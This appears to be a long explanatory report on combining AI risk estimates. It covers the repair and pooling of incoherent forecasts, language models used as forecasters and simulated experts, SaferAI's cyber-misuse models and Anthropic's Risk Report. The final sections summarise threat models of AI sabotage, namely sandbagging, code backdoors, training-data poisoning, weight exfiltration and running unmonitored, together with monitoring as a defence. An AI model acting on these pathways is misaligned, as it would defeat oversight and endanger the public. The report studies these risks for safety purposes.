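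These results come from questions with known answers, often with probabilities near the middle of the scale. For rare AI harms, a judge can give perfectly coherent estimates by calculating them all from one bad guess. A team that knows its estimates will be weighted by coherence has a reason to do this.

### Repair first or pool first?

When several people are both incoherent and in disagreement, the analyst can repair each person's estimates and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks when the order matters. The example has two flu experts. Amira gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic will come in a given year and a 10% chance that it won't. Benito gives 20% and 60%. Suppose Amira gets 40% of the weight:

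| Method of repair | Repair, then average | Average, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to each figure (least squares) | 46% | 46% |
| Multiply each figure by the same factor | 48% | 44% |

Pettigrew proves that if one repairs estimates by least squares and combines them with ordinary averages, the result is the same whether the repair comes before or after the averaging. The order also doesn't matter if one repairs by multiplication, which comes from a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and uses geometric averages. Mixing the methods makes the order matter. These results apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

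The order of averaging and repairing can matter even for least squares when one event is a special case of another. Suppose one team puts the chance of a pathogen attack at 0.4% and the chance of a state-funded one at 0.2%. A second team gives 0.1% and 0.3%, which is impossible. Averaging first gives 0.25% for both. These figures are coherent and need no repair, but they imply that every attacker has state funding. Repairing the second team's figures first makes them both 0.2%, and the averages are then 0.3% and 0.2%. For AI risk, it seems better to check each team's figures before pooling them, because averaging can hide one team's mistake.

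### Language models as forecasters

Some cyber risk models use language models as simulated experts, whose forecasts can also be incoherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with ten kinds of check. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, and another applies the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities.

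Their main metric is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against an automated market that uses the model's forecasts as prices. A check fails if this profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a model would lose by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1, so it is well suited to rare harms. Giving 1% to an event and 89% to its opposite is also wrong by ten points in total, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of that time, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite.

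More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Overall incoherence had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 with the Brier score, depending on the metric and the set of questions. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation, at 0.69 to 0.92, while the check on opposites had a negative correlation for questions drawn from the news. Part of the relationship probably arises because more capable models are better at both tasks. But errors on a general-knowledge exam predicted forecasting accuracy less well than incoherence did, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55.

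In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a share's next-day return, with a separate session for each event. The sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

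They then varied the questions for the most coherent model. Its answers became less coherent when they added a news headline or a user's remark about a gut feeling of 70%. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once removed almost all the incoherence. This doesn't show that the model's forecasts became more accurate, because a model that can see every question can make its answers add up by simple arithmetic. Still, a developer could have one group of people review all five scenarios together.

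Attempts to make models coherent have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. This made it more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its coherence on other checks. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising incoherence during training, but a model might learn similar ways to pass the checks without forecasting well.

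The most informative follow-up is *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026). They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and generated related questions for each original one. Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set removed all the contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They also trained a small model to read the reasons behind all the related forecasts and reconcile the forecasts. This left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%. When the researchers withheld the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%, so the reasons clearly contained information that the numbers did not. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so some of the benefit may come from asking more questions.

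### When repair hides the mistake

The same result supports the main objection to automatic repair. Two estimates may conflict because somebody made a mistake, and a formula that uses only the numbers can't identify who made it.

In the cyberattack example, suppose the third team arrived at 1.2% because it forgot attacks through suppliers, and the right figure is 2%. Only that estimate was wrong before the repair, but all three are wrong after it. The first two have fallen to 0.73% each, and the total of 1.47% is still 27% too low. Anyone who sees only the repaired figures has no reason to look for the missing attacks, which the teams would probably have found in one conversation.

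Repair can also produce figures that nobody believes. The invented developer's chief executive put the total risk at 0.8%, while the cyber team put the risk from its scenario alone at 1.0%. Least squares moves both to 0.9% and leaves the other four estimates unchanged. The set is now coherent, but it implies that the other four harms never occur in a year without a major cyberattack. The nearest coherent set lies at the edge of what the rules allow, where estimates often have odd implications like this one.

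Defenders of repair can reply that decisions need one set of figures, and that some conflicts are just noise. If two teams round their answers differently, tracing the difference is a waste of time, and no one could interview the 16,000 people in the election study. Leaving the conflict in place also lets a developer quote whichever figure suits it.

These arguments are strong for large panels and small discrepancies. They are weak for a developer with five or ten scenarios, where the analysts work in the same company and each figure may affect a release. Such a developer should trace the large conflicts first, correct any mistakes it finds and use a formula only for what remains. It should also publish both sets of figures:

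| Estimate | Raw | Repaired | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First severe attack hits a power grid | 1.0% | 0.73% | −27% |
| First severe attack hits something else | 1.0% | 0.73% | −27% |
| Any severe attack this year | 1.2% | 1.47% | +22% |

The raw figures let readers see how much the teams disagreed, try other weights, and check later which team was closest. Readers can use the repaired figures in further calculations, such as expected harm, without getting two answers to the same question.

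The developer should choose the distance and the weights before it sees the estimates. If its limit for severe cyberattacks were 1.5% a year, the least-squares total of 1.47% would pass, while the totals of 1.55% and 1.60% from the other two distances would fail.

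## How quantitative AI risk models combine scenarios

The published attempts to apply PRA to AI differ in how they choose scenarios, how they link the steps inside each one, and whether they reach a total. SaferAI's is the most detailed. Murray and colleagues set out its method in six steps:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
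3. Estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, from past data, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of yearly damage.

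Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows the basic arithmetic. Without AI, they assume ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time and then costs the victim about $0.8 million:

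10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

### From 560 combinations to nine

SaferAI narrowed 560 combinations of actor, target and method to a manageable number by dropping near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The last column of the table compares the expected losses without AI and with the best AI of October 2025.

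| Scenario | Attackers | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing to redirect invoice payments | An amateur working alone | Higher |
| 2. Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| 3. Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people with about $10,000 | Higher |
| 4. Flooding a company's servers with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher |
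| 5. Ransomware against a smaller company | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Higher |
| 6. Ransomware against a large company | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Lower |
| 7. Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Leading hacking institutions, such as military units | Higher |
| 8. Sabotage of a large power utility | Leading hacking institutions, such as military units | Higher |
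| 9. Espionage | The most capable states | Lower |

SaferAI chose these nine combinations partly because it expected AI to help with them, so the increases in seven of them are weak evidence about the combinations it left out. Its preference for common attacks biases the selection in the opposite direction, since it excludes attacks that only AI would make possible. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they think novel scenarios are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is more convincing for ordinary crime than for catastrophes, which are rare and often new.

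None of the nine is a self-spreading worm like WannaCry or NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) models that threat in depth and finds that the main bottleneck is developing exploits that spread without user action, give the attacker high privileges and work on widely used software. Modeling one scenario in detail can reveal such a bottleneck, but it only helps estimate total risk if someone fits the scenario into a larger list.

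### Linking steps and paths

Within each scenario, SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or sending stolen data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds. When a tactic can involve several techniques, one of three gates combines them. Suppose that two techniques have success rates of 30% and 20%:

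- **AND:** 6%.
- **OR:** 44%, because the attacker can try both.
- **CHOICE:** 26%, if the attacker can try only one and picks the first 60% of the time.

The CHOICE gate applies when a thief could send data out through a hidden network channel or on an insider's USB stick, but can't risk exposure by trying both. An OR gate would overstate the thief's chance of success because it assumes the thief can try both.

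If a scenario has several complete paths to success, SaferAI combines their chances with the noisy-OR formula, which treats the paths as independent. When two paths share a step, the modeller has to calculate that step only once. Suppose an attacker can get in through either of two routes, each with a 40% chance, and must then encrypt the files, which works 50% of the time. Each full path has a 20% chance, and the formula gives 36%. The right answer is 32%, because the chance of getting in by at least one route is 64% and the shared encryption step then works half the time.

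Experts estimate each tactic's success rate given success at the previous one. Multiplying these rates is correct if an attacker reaches each tactic only after completing all the earlier ones. SaferAI acknowledges that the resulting network can't be used for other questions, such as how much success at one tactic raises the chance of success at another. Outsiders therefore can't run some of the checks they might want to run on the conditional estimates.

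### Sampling one expert at a time

For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. SaferAI fits a distribution to each expert's answers. In each round, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Many thousands of rounds produce a spread of yearly losses.

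Using one expert per round keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 20 groups to make 300 attempts each a year with a 10% success rate, which gives 600 successful attacks. Another expects 5 groups, 100 attempts each and a 2% success rate, which gives 10. The average of the two totals is 305 successful attacks a year. Averaging each factor first gives 12.5 × 200 × 6%, or 150. Averaging the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers premise by premise is the same mistake.

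The simulation still draws a given expert's factors independently. If an expert who is wrong about the number of attempts is probably also wrong about the success rate, the simulated spread of losses will be too narrow.

### Simplifications that push in different directions

SaferAI lists several simplifications, including setting all leak terms (the probability that an outcome arises from causes outside the model) to zero, which lowers the estimate. Treating alternative paths as independent usually raises the estimate, because paths that fail for the same reason give the attacker fewer separate chances.

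The method also treats the number of attackers and their success rate as independent, although success would probably attract more attackers. Suppose each group makes 100 attempts, and there is an even chance of either 5 groups succeeding 2% of the time or 15 groups succeeding 10% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 80. Multiplying the separate averages gives 10 × 100 × 6% = 60, which is a quarter too low.

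Readers raised a similar point about SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. One asked whether attacks would multiply once they became very profitable, and whether defences would then improve. The reply conceded the point but doubted that asking experts directly for the total risk would work better, because experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

Two other assumptions raise the estimates. The cyber models assume that every attacker has full use of the AI, without safeguards, and they leave out new defences that companies would adopt in response. Together, all these simplifications could make the estimates too high or too low.

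### What the nine models found

SaferAI used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws. It compared three levels of AI: no AI, the best AI available in October 2025, and a model able to solve the hardest task used from each benchmark. Estimated losses were generally considerably higher with the hypothetical model than with the 2025 AI. The 2025 AI caused the largest increase in phishing, because models could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios.

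Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then discuss them with the group and revise them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five fictional experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

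The two decreases in the table are partly a product of this procedure. The simulated experts did argue that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the mean from the lowest possible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest possible value *b*:

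mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 51, with a mean of 12. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps attackers might give 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 6. The expert's most likely value is a fifth higher than the baseline's, but the mean is half as large.

Comparing different kinds of figure can also mislead readers. For ransomware against smaller companies, SaferAI's comparison of mean yearly losses shows an increase with the AI of 2025. A reader who instead compared the most likely loss with that AI, $103 million, to the baseline of $102 million would see almost no difference. The first figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the second multiplies a best guess for each factor. The simulated losses run from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, so their mean is well above the peak.

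### Can the nine be added together?

The nine expected losses are all in dollars per year, so they can be added together even if the attacks share causes. The sum would estimate losses from nine narrow cybercrime scenarios. It wouldn't cover all cyber risk, and SaferAI doesn't claim that it would. Murray and colleagues explain that they repeatedly narrowed the scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and that covering much more of the risk would require many more models.

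SaferAI checked its ransomware baseline against reported ransom payments. The ten groups in the model collect about $20 million a year in ransoms and have about 100 members, out of perhaps 3,000 people who carry out such attacks. If all 3,000 earned about the same, the total would be $600 million, fairly close to the $813 million in worldwide payments that the company Chainalysis reports for 2024. The model covers only about 2.5% of those payments. The check is a useful comparison with a base rate, but it tests only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled damage. The rest is the cost of recovery, which SaferAI took from a survey by the security company Sophos.

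Adding the slices also requires care with scenario 3. Criminals who steal passwords and sell them cause little damage themselves, so SaferAI included the cost of ransomware attacks by their customers. In scenario 5, attackers get in through a flaw in a web application, so the two scenarios, read strictly, don't overlap. But the researchers suggest linking models like these into a chain, and anyone who linked these two and then added both rows would count the same ransomware losses twice.

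The uncertainty in the sum would also be large. The same language model estimated the effect of AI in most of the scenarios, so its errors probably go in the same direction. Adding more scenarios would then do little to cancel them.

### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts and experts simulated by a language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared directly. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. Nobody has checked whether the language model also gave lower estimates than human experts would for the other scenarios, but if it did, the risk estimates for those scenarios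 are far too low.

The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only easier tasks, although their instructions said that the first AI could solve the easier tasks too. The human experts, who saw all the tasks together, mostly avoided this inconsistency. Language models' forecasts of share returns were likewise more coherent when the models were given all the questions at once.

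Quarks and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, tested the approach in four ways, which Murray and colleagues summarise. The simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench tasks were harder. They generally expected more capable AI to help attackers more, and they responded sensibly to changes in the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Their reasoning closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. The two human groups evidently differed, so matching one of them can't show that the estimates were accurate.

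Murray and colleagues also tested consistency by taking AI models with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench and asking for a separate estimate based on each score. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, so the choice of benchmark made little difference, but both estimates could still be wrong in the same way. Small differences can also compound over a chain of steps. A ten-step chain has a 5.6% chance of success if each step has a 75% chance, and a 9.0% chance if each step has a 78.6% chance.

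The answers from five fictional experts played by one language model varied less than those of the human experts, and they are not five independent opinions. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on their workshop, also worry about circularity. If language models estimate how dangerous language models are, the estimates may be biased, perhaps strategically, and the problem may get worse as models learn to recognise evaluations. The workshop participants still wanted to pursue the approach, because few people know both AI and a field such as virology, and their time is expensive.

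### Setting limits with a basket of scenarios

SaferAI would like regulators to set risk thresholds using a representative "basket" of scenarios. It proposes four steps: determine how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, translate the general limit into a limit for that scenario, work out how strong the safeguards must be to keep risk below it, and test whether they are that strong.

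A scenario's limit depends on the share of losses attributed to it in the first step. Suppose a government limits yearly losses from ransomware to $4 billion. If scenario 5 accounts for 2.5% of those losses, the same as its share of ransom payments, its limit is $100 million. If it accounts for 5%, its limit is $200 million.

The share may also change as AI improves. In SaferAI's results, expected losses from ransomware rose for smaller companies and fell for large ones. Scaling up from either scenario would therefore give the wrong direction for the other. The basket needs several scenarios from each category, and the regulator has to recalculate the shares for each new generation of AI.

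### Sorting risks into bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, aim for wider coverage with less precise numbers. They go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access let it do, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting with known types of attack. For each of these, assessors ask how competence or incompetence could cause harm. They then trace pathways forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm.

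Assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, and together they give one of ten risk levels. The basic calculation for likelihood, as Murray and colleagues describe it, has three terms:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The results go into a report card that combines estimates across the different aspects of the system.

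Readers can add the lower and upper limits of these bands, which they can't do with adjectives. If six separate scenarios each have an annual probability between 0.1% and 1%, the expected number of them per year is between 0.006 and 0.06. That range still spans a factor of ten, which may accurately reflect how uncertain the probabilities are. As with the five "low" ratings, the six together may belong in a higher band.

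Adding up the scores in the report card would risk counting the same attack more than once. A pathogen attack might depend on a model's planning ability, its knowledge of biology and its access to laboratory software, so it could affect the scores for several aspects. Murray and colleagues themselves object that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. SaferAI avoids this by modelling very few scenarios, but therefore leaves many out.

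### One network for one threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision a regulator or developer must make. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold. Crossing the threshold could trigger a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment. The network includes defences as well as attacks, so it can represent how one affects the other.

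A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model is highly capable at hacking and a 60% chance that defences are strong. The chance that losses cross the threshold depends on both:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable model | 20% | 5% |
| Less capable model | 2% | 0.5% |

If capability and defences are independent, the total chance of crossing the threshold is 4.1%. But defenders can use a highly capable model too. If such a model raises the chance of strong defences to 80%, the total falls to 3.2%. If tests then show that the model is highly capable, the estimate rises to 8%, compared with 11% under independence.

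The network gives a total directly, so nobody has to add up separate scenarios. But it describes individual attacks in less detail than SaferAI's models do, and its total covers only the causes that someone included. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. A modeller can work around this by adding a copy of the network for each month or year, but every copy needs more estimates.

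### When is independence the smaller mistake?

Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Accounting for these links is difficult because the number of pairs grows quickly. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and there is hardly any data for estimating 45 correlations. The estimates may be so uncertain that including them would not improve the model.

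Suppose two steps each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that both succeed is 1%. An expert has to guess the chance that the second succeeds if the first does, and might plausibly say 10%, 30% or 60%, which would put the chance of both at 1%, 3% or 6%. If the true conditional chance is 15%, the chance of both is 1.5%, and none of the guesses is more accurate than assuming independence. If the true conditional chance is 50%, the chance of both is 5%. Assuming independence then gives an estimate five times too low, while the guesses of 30% and 60% give estimates that are fairly close.

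A strong link between parameters is worth including as an extra parameter even if nobody can measure it well, but weak links are better left out. Adding a single common cause also takes far fewer numbers than adding a full set of correlations. For ten parameters, it takes 11: the probability of the cause and the value of each parameter when the cause is present. SaferAI's networks already contain one such cause, the AI's benchmark score, which affects many steps at once.

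The most important missing cause is probably the failure of capability tests to reveal what a model can do, which could make all five of the invented developer's estimates wrong. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other parameter, but they assume in their published models that the test results are accurate. Adding this probability seems more valuable than refining the links between individual attack steps.

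### Should several models be averaged?

Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that the field needs several risk models rather than one. A model used to test whether risk is above a threshold may need a different structure from one used to compare safeguards.

The workshop report treats a partial set of scenarios as a lower bound on the risk, but this holds only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's models leave out most attacks, but they also leave out safeguards and new defences. If these protections would prevent 90% of the modelled losses, the true total could be below the sum of the nine scenarios, even with the missing attacks included.

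Jackson and colleagues favour comparing or averaging models built on different assumptions. Weather forecasters do this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. They can update the weights often because they soon learn what the weather was. AI risk modellers have no similar record of predictions and outcomes for catastrophes, so their weights would have to come from judgment.

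Like automatic repair, averaging can hide a mistake. If one model gives a 0.1% chance of a billion-dollar attack and another gives 10%, the hundredfold gap probably comes from one or two assumptions, and the modellers could learn more from finding them than from the average of about 5%. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point, and add that the same safeguard may work best in two models even when their estimates of the damage differ.

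Even close agreement proves little if the models all rely on Cybench scores and the same few experts.

### Testing a model without accidents

SaferAI's researchers compare their work with the *Reactor Safety Study* in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on their method, and expect their first estimates to be similarly imperfect. The reactor estimates were later tested against a historical record, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to prevent the events that would create one.

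Modellers can test how much a result depends on each input. If doubling a parameter hardly changes the total, an error in that parameter matters little. But if a small change to a parameter moves the total across a threshold, the result can't support a firm decision. Jackson and colleagues consider these tests useful but don't treat them as evidence that a model describes the world correctly.

SaferAI also tested a reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one model and the reasons given for them. The expert knew that some values might be false, but not which ones. In all three cases, the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors. The experiment also shows the value of checking individual steps, because errors can partly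 offset each other when probabilities are multiplied. The original figures were 50%, 70% and 90%, which give a product of 31.5%. The false ones were 85%, 90% and 25%, which give 19.1%. The product changed by less than half, although the third figure was wrong by a factor of 3.6.

Experiments can test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI system and compare their success with that of participants without it. SaferAI wants to publish predictions before such studies begin, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. The studies would test single steps, such as whether a novice can break into a server, but they wouldn't show how many novices would try.

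Crime data could test the larger predictions. One of SaferAI's models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that both steal data and lock files. The researchers think the increase would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, at least one estimate in the model is probably wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because criminals' methods change from year to year anyway. The baseline will also become harder to measure as AI becomes part of everyday hacking, because attackers who don't use it will be harder to find.

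## How company safety frameworks combine their risk assessments

Unlike SaferAI, which publishes figures, the companies that decide whether to release a model mostly describe its risks in words. Each large developer has a frontier safety framework, a public policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has led to unusually detailed assessments. Its third version commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

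### Four ratings and a closing judgment

The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated four threat models:

| Threat model | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
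| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI speeds up research so much that the balance of power shifts or humans lose control | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources get such a weapon with AI's help | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

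Near the end, under a heading for an overall risk assessment, Anthropic concludes that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". This rates four risks separately, and four "low" ratings don't determine the total risk, just as the invented developer's five didn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires the company to assess each threat model and also provide an overall risk assessment, but it devotes only one sentence to the overall assessment and gives no method for it.

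On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February report contains many test scores but no probability for any of the four threats. Anthropic rates three of the four risks "very low" but calls all four "low" in the closing judgment, and it uses both terms for automated R&D within a few pages. "Low" seems to mean both the next level above "very low" and any risk the company finds acceptable.

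### Which risks have a rating

Comparing the invented developer's list with Anthropic's threat models helps find gaps in Anthropic's ratings. The pathogen scenario corresponds to Anthropic's two weapons threat models, and the sabotage and loss-of-control scenarios both fall under its sabotage threat model. Anthropic considers weight theft as a route to weapons but doesn't rate it separately, and it doesn't rate major cyberattacks at all.

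Anthropic says that concentrating on a few risks gives it better safeguards. It left out radiological and nuclear weapons because a lack of materials holds attackers back more than a lack of knowledge does. Both are reasonable ways to set research priorities, but they leave some risks uncounted. Even with perfect estimates, a sum over the four threat models would therefore be only a lower bound on the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models.

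Anthropic's two weapons threat models leave a smaller gap between them, because Anthropic defines each by both the attacker and the weapon. The first covers poorly resourced attackers with known weapons, and the second covers better-resourced attackers with novel ones. An expert-backed team using a known pathogen doesn't clearly fit either. Anthropic may well have considered such teams, but a reader can't tell which rating includes them.

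The threat models for sabotage and automated R&D also overlap. One of Anthropic's worries about automated R&D is that AI models with dangerous goals could use the technology they develop to take control. If a model first corrupted the safety research that would have exposed its goals, the catastrophe would fit both.

### Sabotage as a cause of other catastrophes

Anthropic treats sabotage as something that can make a catastrophe more likely, not as a catastrophe in itself. It gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, reasoning that a 50% increase carries about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself.

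Suppose automated R&D has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, and successful sabotage of safety research this year would raise that to 6%. If such sabotage has a 1% chance of succeeding, it adds 1% × 2 percentage points = 0.02 percentage points to the risk.

The right baseline here is the future risk, because research that a model corrupts today is meant to protect people from later models. Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated R&D is based on the limits of Opus 4.6. Using that rating as the baseline, at 0.01% for example, would imply that sabotage adds only 0.00005 percentage points, which is 400 times too little. So a very low rating for automated R&D today doesn't limit how much harm today's sabotage could cause.

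Anthropic doesn't state whether its R&D rating already allows for sabotage. If it does, adding the 0.02 points would count them twice.

The February report also links sabotage risk to weapons risk. A model that copied itself to outside servers might leave its weights where criminals could steal them more easily. Anthropic also tests for dangerous knowledge of biology using a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, and its main concern about that version is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic considers this very unlikely and saw no clear sign of it, but if a model did sandbag, both the weapons ratings and the sabotage rating could be too low. An outsider can identify these links from the published text but can't assign probabilities to them.

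### Eight pathways with the same defences

Within the sabotage threat model, Anthropic describes eight pathways:

1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research
2. sabotaging a few important experiments or systems
3. leaving backdoors in code for later models
4. poisoning later models' training data
5. copying model weights out and operating independently
6. running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers
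7. sabotaging research at other AI developers
8. distorting decisions in major governments

All eight pathways are mid states in the sense used earlier, since each sets up a later catastrophe without being one. Anthropic expects them to be "sufficiently representative" of the risk, by which it means that a strong case against each pathway would provide reasonably high assurance against catastrophe overall.

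Two defences recur across the pathways. The first is lack of propensity, or evidence that the model has no goals that would lead it to attempt sabotage. Anthropic rates this as a strong mitigating factor for three pathways and a moderate one for five. The second is monitoring and related safeguards, which Anthropic rates as moderate for five pathways and weak for three. Other defences, such as ordinary security tools against backdoors, apply to particular pathways.

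If the assessment of the model's goals were wrong, all eight pathways would lose a main defence at once. Anthropic largely accepts this. It says its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings are "load-bearing" for most of the pathways, and warns that a large change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially.

The claim that the list is representative also depends on the shared defences. Anthropic claims that the eight pathways, together with others that the same mitigations would stop, cover the vast majority of the risk. It doesn't claim that the list is complete, and it doesn't think anyone deeply understands the full range of such risks. This is a sensible way to argue about unlisted scenarios, but it works only as long as the shared defences hold. If they fail, they fail for the unlisted pathways too, so the leak term would grow at the same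 time as the listed risks.

Anthropic avoids the splitting problem here because its sabotage rating, which is given in words, covers all the pathways together. How far this total exceeds the risk from one pathway depends on how much the pathways overlap. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run for the later reports, found that the absolute risk from several such threats was similar and low. If eight pathways carry similar risks, the total could be anywhere from one to eight times the risk from a single pathway.

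### Anthropic's own risk and the industry's

Anthropic gives each of its risk ratings for sabotage and automated R&D two meanings. One is marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. The other is what Anthropic calls absolute risk, which is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic considered "very low" correct in both senses.

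Keeping the industry's total risk "very low" can require Anthropic's own risk to be much lower still. Suppose "very low" means below 0.1% a year and there are ten similar developers. If their risks don't overlap, each developer's risk must stay below about 0.01%, a tenth of that threshold. If all ten would contribute to the same catastrophes, each developer's risk could be close to 0.1%.

The two senses would diverge if the risks rose. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current one doesn't, because Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly because its own share is small, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with competitors. If that argument plays a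 major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. These rules make the argument visible, but ten companies could still each justify continuing because their own share is small.

### Historical analogies as a filter

Anthropic uses history mainly to choose which threats to study. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or have done little damage, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Chemical and biological terrorism would get lower priority based on history alone, since past attacks were rare and killed few people. Anthropic still studies it because of the possible scale of an attack and because preliminary analysis suggests AI could make attacks materially more likely.

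It cites Righetti's study of bioterrorism for that second point, which allows a rough numerical comparison. Without new safeguards, Righetti's two capability thresholds add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If safeguards across the industry stopped 95% of that increase, about 0.04 percentage points would remain. "Very low but not negligible" seems a fair description of 0.04%, but someone might also use it for 0.4%, so readers can't tell from the published rating which is meant.

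That factor of ten matters because the harm is so large. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If every such epidemic cost as much, a yearly chance of 0.04% would mean an expected harm of $6.4 billion a year, and 0.4% would mean $64 billion. Both figures are probably too high, since most epidemics in Righetti's model needn't be that severe, but a very low probability can still mean a large expected harm.

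### METR's reviews

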